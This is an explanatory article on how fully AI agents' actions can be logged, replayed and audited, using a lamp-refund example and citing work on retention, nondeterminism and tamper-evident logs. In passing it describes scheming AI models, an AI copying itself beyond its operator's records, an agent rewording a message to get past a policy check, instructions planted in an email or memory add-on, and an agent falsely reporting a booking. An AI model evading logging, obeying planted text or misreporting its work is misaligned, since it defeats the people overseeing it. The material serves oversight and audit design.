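# How completely AI agents can be recorded, compared with human workers

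## The claim that AI agents can be fully recorded and people cannot

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a payment. The software can keep a copy of everything the model receives and produces. No employer can keep such a complete record of an employee, who thinks silently, talks to colleagues in the corridor and goes home at night. This difference suggests that AI agents may be easier to hold to account than people. It would also put an AI system acting against its operators at a disadvantage that a disloyal employee doesn't have. The size of that disadvantage depends on what operators actually store and on how much human work computers now record as well.

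### One refund, handled twice

A customer writes to a shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for $80 back.

A support clerk opens a customer's email asking for a refund, looks up the order, and asks a colleague whether the refund policy, which she only half remembers, covers breakage in transit. The colleague says it does. She approves the refund and sends a short apology. The shop now has the customer's email, her reply, and a payment record with the amount, the time and her user name. It may also have a log of the pages she opened. It has no record of her conversation with the colleague, and no way to tell whether she approved the refund because of the policy or because she wanted to finish work for the day.

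*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an AI agent doing almost exactly the same job. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund below a fixed limit, send a confirmation, and base its explanation on policy text that it looked up. Each step is a request to software, which can store the request and the reply.

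| | What the shop can have on file: clerk | What the shop can have on file: AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information received | The email and the order page, but not the colleague's answer | The instructions, the email and every lookup result, word for word |
| Policy consulted | Perhaps a page view | The exact text that the lookup returned |
| Reasons | Whatever the clerk remembers when a manager asks | Any reasoning text that the model wrote before it acted |
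| Action | The payment entry and the reply | The payment entry, the reply, and each request with its details |

### How the loop works

The model itself is a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, set by training. It works on tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. The tokens available to it at a given moment are its context. For each token, the model computes many temporary numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce the next token.

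A model can't open a file or pay a refund on its own. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, search for something or otherwise act. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. The ordered record of a run is its transcript. It includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they act.

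The important detail is that the harness sends the history again every time. Codex keeps its requests "stateless", meaning that the server doesn't need to remember the previous one. If the model takes account at step five of the fact that the lamp broke in transit, it can do so because those words are in its context. Write $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $y_t$ for what the model returns and $o_t$ for the result of the tool call. Then

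$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t, o_t),$$

and $y_t$ depends only on $c_t$, the weights, and some randomness in how the software picks tokens. An operator who stores the first context and then every $y_t$ and $o_t$ has all the text that went into the model and all the text that came out.

The current context stops being a complete record when a run gets long enough. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. After that, a full transcript exists only if the harness saved the earlier text elsewhere.

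### What exactly the claim is

Everything that reaches or leaves the model passes through software that its operator runs, so the operator could store all of it. There is no single place to record everything a person takes in and does. A shop clerk reads a screen that the shop controls, but she also hears her colleagues and the radio, and remembers a customer from last month.

An agent's operator is often two companies, though. In Bolin's example, the harness runs on the user's machine and the model runs on OpenAI's server, which adds a message of its own to the context and decides the order of the context's first parts. The model's reasoning comes back to the harness as a summary plus an encrypted block. If the customer chooses what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's decryption key but not the data, according to Bolin, so the customer holds the encrypted reasoning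 and OpenAI holds the key. Everything still went through software that somebody ran, but it doesn't follow that any one party ends up with a complete, readable copy.

The claim is also limited to what the model received and produced, not what happened in the world. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent can finish with a message that it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The transcript would record that message perfectly, but finding out whether the flight was booked would still require checking the database.

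### Recordable, recorded, retained

The claim depends heavily on what "can be recorded" means. A signal is *recordable* if someone could store it, *recorded* if someone did, and *retained* if the copy still exists when somebody asks for it. An agent's tool calls are always recordable by whoever runs the harness. Whether they are recorded depends on how the developers wrote the harness, and whether they are retained depends on settings, storage bills and privacy commitments. Under Zero Data Retention, the text passes through the provider's computers, but the provider deliberately keeps no copy. If a clerk asks her colleague a question, that is recordable too, since a phone on the desk could record it, even if nobody does. Most people would object to being recorded this way.

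Records also vary in completeness. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose log shows that it queried a database, but not the wording of the query or the data returned. The paper separates the share of relevant actions that appear in the log from the share of necessary details recorded for each action. A log can score high on the first measure and low on the second, as it would if the entry for the lamp showed a successful refund at 14:02 but not the amount or the customer.

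In their other main example, the log lacks context. It shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent reworded it, and a human approved the second. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or tried to get around it.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log never captures, no number of logged events can show whether the agent followed it. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, but the log has no field for approvals. Even a log of ten million refunds wouldn't show whether the agent got approval for the ones that needed it.

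They judge that in most deployed agent systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. This is a position paper's assessment, not a count of deployments, but it is very different from the claim that everything is on file. Delay doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since in their tests a checkpoint that wrote a tamper-evident record before each action added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, which suggests that not all developers already do so.

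None of the three states amounts to understanding why the model acted as it did. An operator can have every token of a run and the model's weights without knowing why the model approved the refund.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than today's agents. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which asks when the law should demand explanations of automated decisions, points out that designers can make an AI system store its exact inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. Human explanations are less reliable because bias and social pressure affect them.

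But the same paper gives people one advantage. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still explain a diagnosis after a patient sues. The law seldom requires people to document their decisions, and the paper assumes that they will retain what they need to explain them later. What they retain is a poor record, but it exists without anyone planning for it. An AI system keeps an exact record only if someone designed it to, and otherwise has nothing comparable to offer.

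*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) develops the argument for one legal problem, proving discrimination in decisions such as hiring and university admissions. If a manager turns down a woman and a court asks why, the manager may lie or honestly not know, and written evidence of a bad motive is rare. If the firm used a hiring algorithm, the court could examine the outcome its designers told it to predict, the facts about applicants it had available and the past cases it learned from. The court could also run the decision again with one characteristic changed, which is impossible with a manager. On this account, it matters little that the code is hard to read, because the test works on the data and the algorithm's behavior.

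Kleinberg and colleagues say only that each of these components "is, or at least could be, stored" in a firm's normal operations. The benefits depend on laws that make firms store the components and open them to examination. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The researchers concede that web search and online advertising companies, whose systems retrain constantly, may not keep enough to reconstruct a system as it stood at a given moment. On cost, the researchers point to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, a summary of the work for general readers, adds that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work. *Algorithms as discrimination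 detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), published by the same four researchers a year later, again makes the case conditional on changes to law and regulation.

Some of this carries over to agents. An agent's inputs and outputs can also be stored, and someone still has to require it. But the hiring algorithm scores applicants against one stated outcome, which it learned to do from a fixed file of past cases. A refund agent has no single stated outcome that a court could inspect in the same way, and it processes new text at every step.

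A related argument in the AI safety debate is that developers have complete control over what an AI receives. They can try one prompt after another without the AI knowing, and restore it to its exact original state after each experiment. Employers have no such control over workers. This indirectly supports the claim about records, because anyone with full control over the inputs would also have a full list of them. However, the argument seems to fit a model under test better than an agent at work. The shop's agent reads emails written by customers, and if it browses the web, it takes in pages that nobody at the shop has seen. The operator has less control over these inputs, but the harness can still record all of them.

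*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, makes the claim explicitly about AI agents. It applies to AI the legal and economic theory of people who act on behalf of others. Kolt writes that complete monitoring of human agents is "rarely, if ever, possible", because it costs too much or takes skills the employer lacks, whereas AI agents "can be designed to automatically produce detailed records of their activities". Kolt traces this to earlier work on accidents involving machines, including a 2019 article by Lemley and Casey, who expected self-driving cars to provide a better record of a crash than human memory does.

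Kolt adds that visibility into AI agents "remains limited". Agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision, researchers understand the underlying models poorly, and people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies build and test the models. These are problems of reading, understanding and access, and all of them could persist even with a perfect transcript. The same is true of one of Kolt's human examples, a company that lacks the knowledge to judge whether an outside engineer met the safety standards. A word-for-word record of an AI engineer's work would do little to help that company judge it.

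### Why it matters for AI risk

Writers on AI risk often list advantages that digital minds would have over people even if they were no more intelligent, usually including speed as well as the ability to be copied. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses copying to argue that "merely human-level" AI could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. Being easier to record, however, is a disadvantage for AI. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies inside an AI company with AI models that scheme against it, and notes that the spies go unmonitored for large amounts of time, since employees will probably keep some privacy. A model that runs only in the company's own harness has no such private time, as long as everything it does passes through the operator's software. If an AI system copied itself to a computer elsewhere,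 its former operator would have no transcript of what it did there.

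## What a complete record of an AI agent contains and whether it can be replayed

A complete record has to capture what passes through the harness at every step of the loop. For example, the agent handling the lamp refund looks up the order, reads the refund policy, and then asks to pay out $80. At that last step, the model's context begins with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The model makes its request as a tool call, which the harness checks against the shop's rules before running it.

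An invented log of this one step could look like this:

```
14:02:07.110  request   model requested: model-x
                        temperature 1.0, seed 7719
                        system prompt: version 12, full text stored
                        tools offered: lookup_order, read_policy, issue_refund, send_email
                        context: 6,412 tokens, full text stored
14:02:10.702  response  model reported: model-x-2026-09-30
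                        reasoning: "Section 4 covers breakage in transit. $80 is under the limit."
                        tool call: issue_refund(order="A-1093", amount=80.00)
14:02:10.709  check     rule: refunds up to $100 need no manager
                        authorized by: R. Osei, head of support (standing permission)
14:02:11.031  result    status: ok, payment: P-55820
14:02:11.033  update    result added, context now 6,540 tokens
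```

The arguments and the result show what the agent did, and the other fields help explain why. The record should include each tool's full definition because models are sensitive to how a tool is described. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which a longer or more positive description made models choose a tool more often. If the shop's agent kept issuing refunds that it should have passed to a person, the cause could be one line in the refund tool's description, which a log with only the tool's name would omit.

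The log has two entries for the model because a name like "model-x" can point to different weights in different months. Even the same weights can behave differently depending on which company's servers run them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that host Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights. The tests compared rough statistics about tool calls, and some hosts scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version.

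The temperature sets how readily the software picks a token other than the most likely one, and the seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers it uses to pick. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings someone requested and the settings the harness sent.

The authorizing person is probably the hardest field to fill in. The customer asked for the refund, but the power to spend the shop's money came from whoever at the shop allowed the agent to pay out small sums. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from the human user through the company operating the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents it starts, down to the tool that carries out the action. A valid password or key shows only that some agent had access to the payment system. An auditor also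 needs to know whose authority the agent was using, for what task, and who passed that authority on.

Surapani and colleagues also want the log to record where each piece of context came from. An email inbox is a tool the agent reads, but strangers can write to it. If the log mixes everything into one block of text, an auditor may not be able to tell the shop's instructions from ones that somebody planted in a complaint about a lamp.

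### A system that logs nearly all of this

Hagar built TRACE, a software package for running experiments on AI agents, on top of an open-source harness called Pi. TRACE attaches a logger that it doesn't expose to the agent. For each run, it stores the system prompt, the complete context before every model call, the exact request sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and tool call, and any changes to files in the agent's workspace. It also stores the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported.

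It also logs memory, meaning notes about the user that a harness carries over from earlier sessions. The log shows which notes the harness selected, how it turned them into text, where it inserted them, and whether anything modified them.

Hagar's own experiment is a good reason to record text that users never see. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. For a given question, every model received the same ten search results. In nine trials out of ten, the harness also inserted a short memory about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media raised citations of an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points, though the effect varied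 a lot between models. A memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference. Someone with only the question, the search results and the answer couldn't have explained why two runs differed.

TRACE shows that near-complete logging of text is practical when one person controls the harness. It doesn't show that commercial products log this much, and Hagar notes that these products often give outsiders only a partial view of their memory systems. The six models run on their developers' servers, so TRACE includes the text but not the weights or activations. Hagar's list of logged data also doesn't mention an authorizing person, which a shop would need to record even though a laboratory experiment hardly needs to.

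### What makes a record auditable

Nian and colleagues, whose distinction between logging an action and logging its details came up earlier, set a stricter standard than a list of fields. They ask what an auditor would need to reach a verdict, and break the verdict into five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma).$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its circumstances, $\nu$ is whether the action complied with policy, $r$ is who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ is what protects the record from alteration. A log can support any four of these without supporting the fifth.

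Their own software does not fully record responsibility. It sits between an agent and its tools and logs the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call, which is most of what the lamp log contains. It identifies the component that made the call, but not the whole chain behind it. If one agent handed a task to another, which then used a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data, the log would include the second agent's call but not the fact that the first agent started the task.

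Coverage percentages also need careful reading. Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, such as a retry or an approval, and point out that a log covering 90% of phases could be missing one step or a thousand. A missing phase is also ambiguous. If the lamp log had no approval entry, either nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an unsolved measurement problem.

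They also tested how much an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text as the model generates it, so someone with the right key can identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution of whole agents fell to 21–24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives they tried. The method could help settle who wrote a passage, but it can't recover details that left no trace in the surviving text.

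### Why text can stand for the whole computation

The lamp log doesn't record what happened inside the model, which computes an enormous number of activations for every token. Anyone who has the recorded tokens and the same weights can compute those activations again.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the calculation. Write $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the tokens in the context and $\theta$ for the weights. The model turns the tokens into a table of numbers with one row per token,

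$$H = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_m).$$

It then takes the last row, $h_m$, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{m+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_m; \theta) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_m).$$

The only random step is when the software draws the next token from these probabilities. Suppose the model gave "approve" a probability of 70% and "escalate" 30%, and the software drew "approve". The log then contains the word "approve". The activations for the next token depend on which word was drawn, not on the random number that led to it, so an investigator can compute them without the seed.

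A single pass over the finished text of a run produces the activations for every token, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Karvonen and colleagues note that such a pass is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. If the harness shortened the context during the run, the investigator needs each version of the context, because the model generated the later tokens from the shortened one.

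Recomputed activations don't prove that the model wrote the text. If someone forged a line in the lamp log, the model would still produce normal activations for it. Karvonen and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods that check a provider's work by comparing activations.

The seed helps with this problem. Most software for running models picks each token with a rule of the form

$$x_{m+1} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

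where $\ell_i$ is the score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a pseudo-random number that the seed determines. A verifier who has the seed can work out which token the rule should have picked at every position and compare it with the record. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three possible alternatives. The check was sensitive enough to detect, within 300 tokens, that a provider was running a compressed version of the model with 4-bit numbers. So an operator who wants the log to count as evidence of what the model wrote has good reason to keep the seed, even though recovering the activations doesn't require it.

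Recomputing a model's activations requires its weights. A company that rents a model from a provider can read its own logs but can't recompute the activations, because only the provider has the weights. If the provider retires the model and deletes the weights, the text remains but nobody can recover the activations.

### How much storage a record takes

Text is very small compared with the computation behind it. A token can be stored as a number identifying its place in the vocabulary, and 4 bytes are more than enough for that. Take an agent that makes 200 model calls, each of which adds 5,000 tokens to the context. The run produces

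$$200 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or 4 MB.

A logger that saves the full context at every call, as TRACE does, stores the early tokens again and again. The context has 5,000 tokens at the first call, 10,000 at the second and a million at the last, so the total is

$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 100{,}500{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or 402 MB. Saving only the additions avoids the repetition, as long as the log also notes every time the harness deletes or rewrites something.

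For the activations, assume a model with 100 layers (successive stages of computation) that represents each token at each layer by 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes. One such list of numbers per layer comes to

$$100 \times 16{,}000 \times 2 = 3{,}200{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or 3.2 MB for a single token and 3.2 TB for the run. That is 800,000 times as much as the text. Models also compute many other intermediate numbers within each layer, which this leaves out.

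As a middle option, an operator could store short fingerprints compressed from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues report that existing methods for making them typically need 5 to 20 bytes per token. The fingerprints are enough to check a later recomputation against the original, but not to reconstruct the activations.

| What the operator stores for the 200-call run | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token once | 4 MB |
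| Activation fingerprints | 5–20 MB |
| The full context at every call | 402 MB |
| One list of activations per layer for every token | 3.2 TB |

The same arithmetic gives a rough storage bill for a hypothetical large provider that processes a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) tokens a month and pays $20 a month per terabyte. Storing each token once would take 4,000 TB and cost $80,000 a month. If the provider kept every month's tokens, the bill would grow by that amount each month and reach $960,000 a month after a year. Storing the activations for one month's tokens would cost $64 billion a month.

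The estimate for text could be too high, because a count of processed tokens normally includes context that agents send repeatedly. In the 200-call run, the model processes about 100 million tokens to produce a record of one million. But the estimate also leaves out backup copies, search indexes and security, as well as screenshots and other files that take up far more space than text. Even if these multiplied the cost by ten, storage would still cost little compared with running the models. Privacy and contracts probably affect what companies keep more than the price of disks does.

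### Running the agent again

Recomputing activations does not change the recorded text. But if an investigator has the model generate its answer again from the same context, the new answer will often be different.

This happens even when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, with no random draw. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input through Qwen-3-235B, a large Chinese model, produced 80 different outputs. The test comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 on its research blog, *Connectionism*.

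The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. The post, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, attributes the differences mainly to how busy the server is, rather than to parallel hardware finishing additions in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. The shop's agent could therefore write a different reply depending on how many other people are using the server.

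When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it then has a different context. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the batch size or the number or type of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most models) can cause this. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, across 12 such setups, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% and the outputs of reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

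The 98% match that Karvonen and colleagues found came from a verifier that returned to the recorded text after every token, so one mismatch didn't affect the next comparison. A fresh run has no such correction. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, the chance of matching 100 in a row would be $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. The Thinking Machines team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects them, which makes results repeatable on the same hardware and software but slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes making only certain requests repeatable, such as safety audits, since most users don't need repeatable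 results. Matching results across different types of chip is still harder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers exact repetition a solvable engineering problem, and the evidence seems to support that for an operator who controls the whole system.

The provider of a hosted model may change the weights, the chips or the way it handles requests, and a customer can't undo those changes by setting a seed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for AI agents, calls rerunning an agent after such changes "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

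The outside world changes as well. If an investigator reran the lamp refund a month later, the order database would show that the shop had already paid it. The usual solution is to play back the recorded results instead of contacting the real systems. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that does this for the model too. When the harness makes a request that matches one in the log, the software returns the recorded response instead of calling the model, so the model's unpredictability doesn't affect the result.

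According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), such a playback is faithful only if the starting state, code and settings are the same and the harness's own steps are predictable. The log must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the software must check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the recorded answer. A harness that reads the current time without logging it would break these conditions. The strict mode in *The Log is the Agent* detects this kind of hidden input.

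Playback lets an investigator step through what happened, but it doesn't help much in working out what the agent would have done if something had been different. Suppose the investigator changes the policy text so that it no longer covers breakage in transit. The agent may now look up the manufacturer's warranty, and the log has no result for that search. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a fixed list of recorded responses isn't enough in this situation and that the experiment needs a rule for unmatched requests. When a request has no match, NovaFabric stops the replay with an error.

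To find out what the agent would have done, the investigator has to call the model again, preferably many times. Hagar ran every combination of model, memory and question ten times for this reason. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted courts to rerun a hiring algorithm with one characteristic changed. An investigator can do something similar with an agent, but the result is a frequency. For example, the agent might refuse the refund in seven of ten runs under the changed policy.

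When an agent has memory outside its context, the context shows which notes the harness gave the model, but not the notes it left out or the files the agent could have opened. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit a memory file that influences its later behavior. If the operator logged only a session after that edit, an investigator would see an odd instruction in the context with no sign of where it came from. A full record therefore must include the history of the memory files as well as the transcripts.

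### Whether the log itself can be trusted

A log is an ordinary file that someone with access can edit. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry without leaving a trace. Level 1 allows new entries but no deletions or reordering, level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident protection.

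A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and practically any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, its fingerprint is

$$d_i = \mathrm{hash}(d_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If the lamp refund is entry 40 and somebody changes $80 to $8, $d_{40}$ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. Anyone with a copy of the file can check this without trusting the shop.

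But a shop that holds the whole file can delete entry 40 and recompute every later fingerprint, which leaves a consistent chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about a small open-source package that keeps hash-chained logs for AI agents, describes the usual remedy, in which an outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness recorded 60 entries on Tuesday and the shop later produces a chain with 59 for the same period, at least one entry is missing. A witness run by the shop would prove nothing to a customer. Signatures don't solve the problem either if the shop holds the signing key, because it can sign the rewritten chain.

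When a log is signed matters for the same reason. Nian and colleagues point out that a later signature can't show that the log was unaltered before it was signed. If the shop writes its log on Monday and signs it on Friday, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log in between.

A tamper-evident log may also contain very little. Halo-record protects privacy by storing a hash of each tool call's arguments and a summary with sensitive values removed, never the raw arguments. An auditor who already suspects the agent refunded $80 on order A-1093 could test that guess against the hash, but couldn't read the amount from it.

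None of these methods can detect an action that never reached the log. A witness who counts 60 entries can't tell that there should have been 61. Gaps can occur without any dishonesty. NovaFabric's recorder "fails open" by default, which means that if it hits an error, the agent keeps working and the record may have a gap. This is a reasonable choice for a shop that doesn't want a logging fault to stop all refunds. The alternative is a checkpoint that must write the record before it lets the action through, like the one Nian and colleagues tested.

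The agent may be able to write to the place where its record is stored. NovaFabric therefore treats a finished run's files as untrusted, and it removes and notes any links or special files created during the run.

To find a missing entry, an auditor needs a second record that somebody else keeps. In the lamp case, that could be the payment company's list of transactions. If it includes an $80 refund that the agent's log doesn't, the log is incomplete, even if its hashes match.

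## What AI operators log and keep in practice

The payment company's list is one of several records of the lamp refund that the shop doesn't control. Suppose the shop's agent uses a model hosted by OpenAI and checks the lamp's warranty on the manufacturer's website. OpenAI, the shop, the manufacturer, the payment company and the customer would each have part of the record and delete it on different schedules.

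### Who holds which part

| Holder | What it can store about the refund | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (model provider) | Everything the harness sent to the model, the original reasoning and the model's replies | Steps the harness took without telling the model, such as looking up a manager's approval |
| The shop (deploying company) | Prompts, tool calls, results, rule checks and approvals | The original reasoning, the weights and the activations |
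| The manufacturer and the payment company (tool owners) | The requests they received and the answers they gave | Why the agent made the request |
| The customer (user) | The emails | Everything between the complaint and the reply |

The shop is in the best position to keep a useful record, because its harness takes part in every step. But developers often build these logs to find bugs, and such logs may omit who authorized an action. A programmer fixing a crash in the refund agent needs the arguments of the failed call, but doesn't need the name of the head of support. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. A history of what the agent did was clearly visible in 37 of the documents, but the limits of its authority were clear in only 17. The paper points out that a tool history may show that an agent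 sent a message without showing which request authorized that recipient or which policy allowed the message.

These counts cover only what outsiders can read, and one person did most of the classifying. The companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, the software Nian and colleagues built has the same gap.

Even a log that a company pays for can be incomplete. For a time in 2025, Microsoft's Copilot assistant could read a customer's files without the expected entry appearing in the audit log.

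Agents often reach outside tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI models in a standard format. OpenAI treats these servers as third parties, so whoever runs the server decides how long to keep what the agent sent. If the agent works on a temporary computer hosted by OpenAI, OpenAI deletes the computer's files when it expires. So the shop's transcript might show that the agent made a spreadsheet of refunds even though nobody has the spreadsheet any more.

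The record splits further if the manufacturer also uses an agent to answer warranty questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents under a single organization, agents that several organizations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A single organization can require one log format for all its agents, and two companies can agree on one by contract. On the open internet, the shop would have its own agent's transcript and the messages it received, but no right to see the other agent's transcript.

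### How long model providers keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for business customers who connect their software to its models. These logs can contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. OpenAI also stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work, for periods that vary widely by feature. It stores none for audio transcription, keeps responses from its main interface for 30 days by default, and keeps conversation objects and the state of its agents service until the customer deletes them. Two shops that use the same model could therefore have very different records at OpenAI because their programmers chose different features.

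Under Zero Data Retention, which requires OpenAI's approval, the company leaves the customer's content out of the abuse logs and ignores any request to store a response. Several services, including the agents service, aren't eligible and may still keep data. OpenAI also retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. To avoid processing the same prompt twice, it may keep some of the model's activations, called "key/value tensors", in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours.

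In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. In September, Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that businesses had objected that the rule kept them from using the best models with sensitive information. The 30-day minimum remains the default, but Anthropic now lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention until they can move to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

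The terms for consumers let companies keep more of the record. The figures below for consumer products and for Google are from the companies' terms in late 2025.

| Service | How long the provider keeps the text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, business interface | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and longer for some features |
| OpenAI with Zero Data Retention | Not kept, with the exceptions above |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
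| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default |
| Claude, consumer | Up to five years if the user allows training on the chats |
| Google, Gemini business interface | 55 days for abuse monitoring |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

A model provider may keep an ordinary person's chat for years but keep no record of a bank's agent that moves millions of dollars. This makes commercial sense because the bank has bargaining power and legal duties of confidentiality, but it means the bank's own log may be the only one. OpenAI lets qualifying organizations choose their own retention period, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. For ChatGPT Enterprise, it also offers an interface through which a company can copy conversation logs into its own compliance software. If the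 company deletes a conversation through that interface, OpenAI keeps it for at most another 30 days.

OpenAI is trying to get the benefits of a longer record without reading it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests. The text stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't read the text. The customer can then investigate and choose whether to share more.

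This arrangement seems good when a thief is using the shop's agent with a stolen password. It's less good when the shop itself is the suspect, because the suspect then holds the evidence needed to investigate OpenAI's alert. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention from a customer for a specific model, after written notice. In some of those cases, its staff could read the content its classifiers flag.

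### Why customers get a summary of the reasoning

The shop also can't log the model's full reasoning, whatever its retention settings, if the provider returns only a readable summary, as OpenAI does with Codex.

One reason is that a rival can collect thousands of a strong model's transcripts and train a weaker model on them, which is called distillation. Written-out reasoning makes especially good training material. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's assessment of its own models' risks, describes two defenses. Anthropic has summarized its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Claude Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to replace remarks of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls with shorter paraphrases.

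Anthropic tested the defenses by training models on its production transcripts and measuring how much the models improved. With the defenses on, the improvement on programming and hacking tasks was clearly smaller, but the results for biology were mixed.

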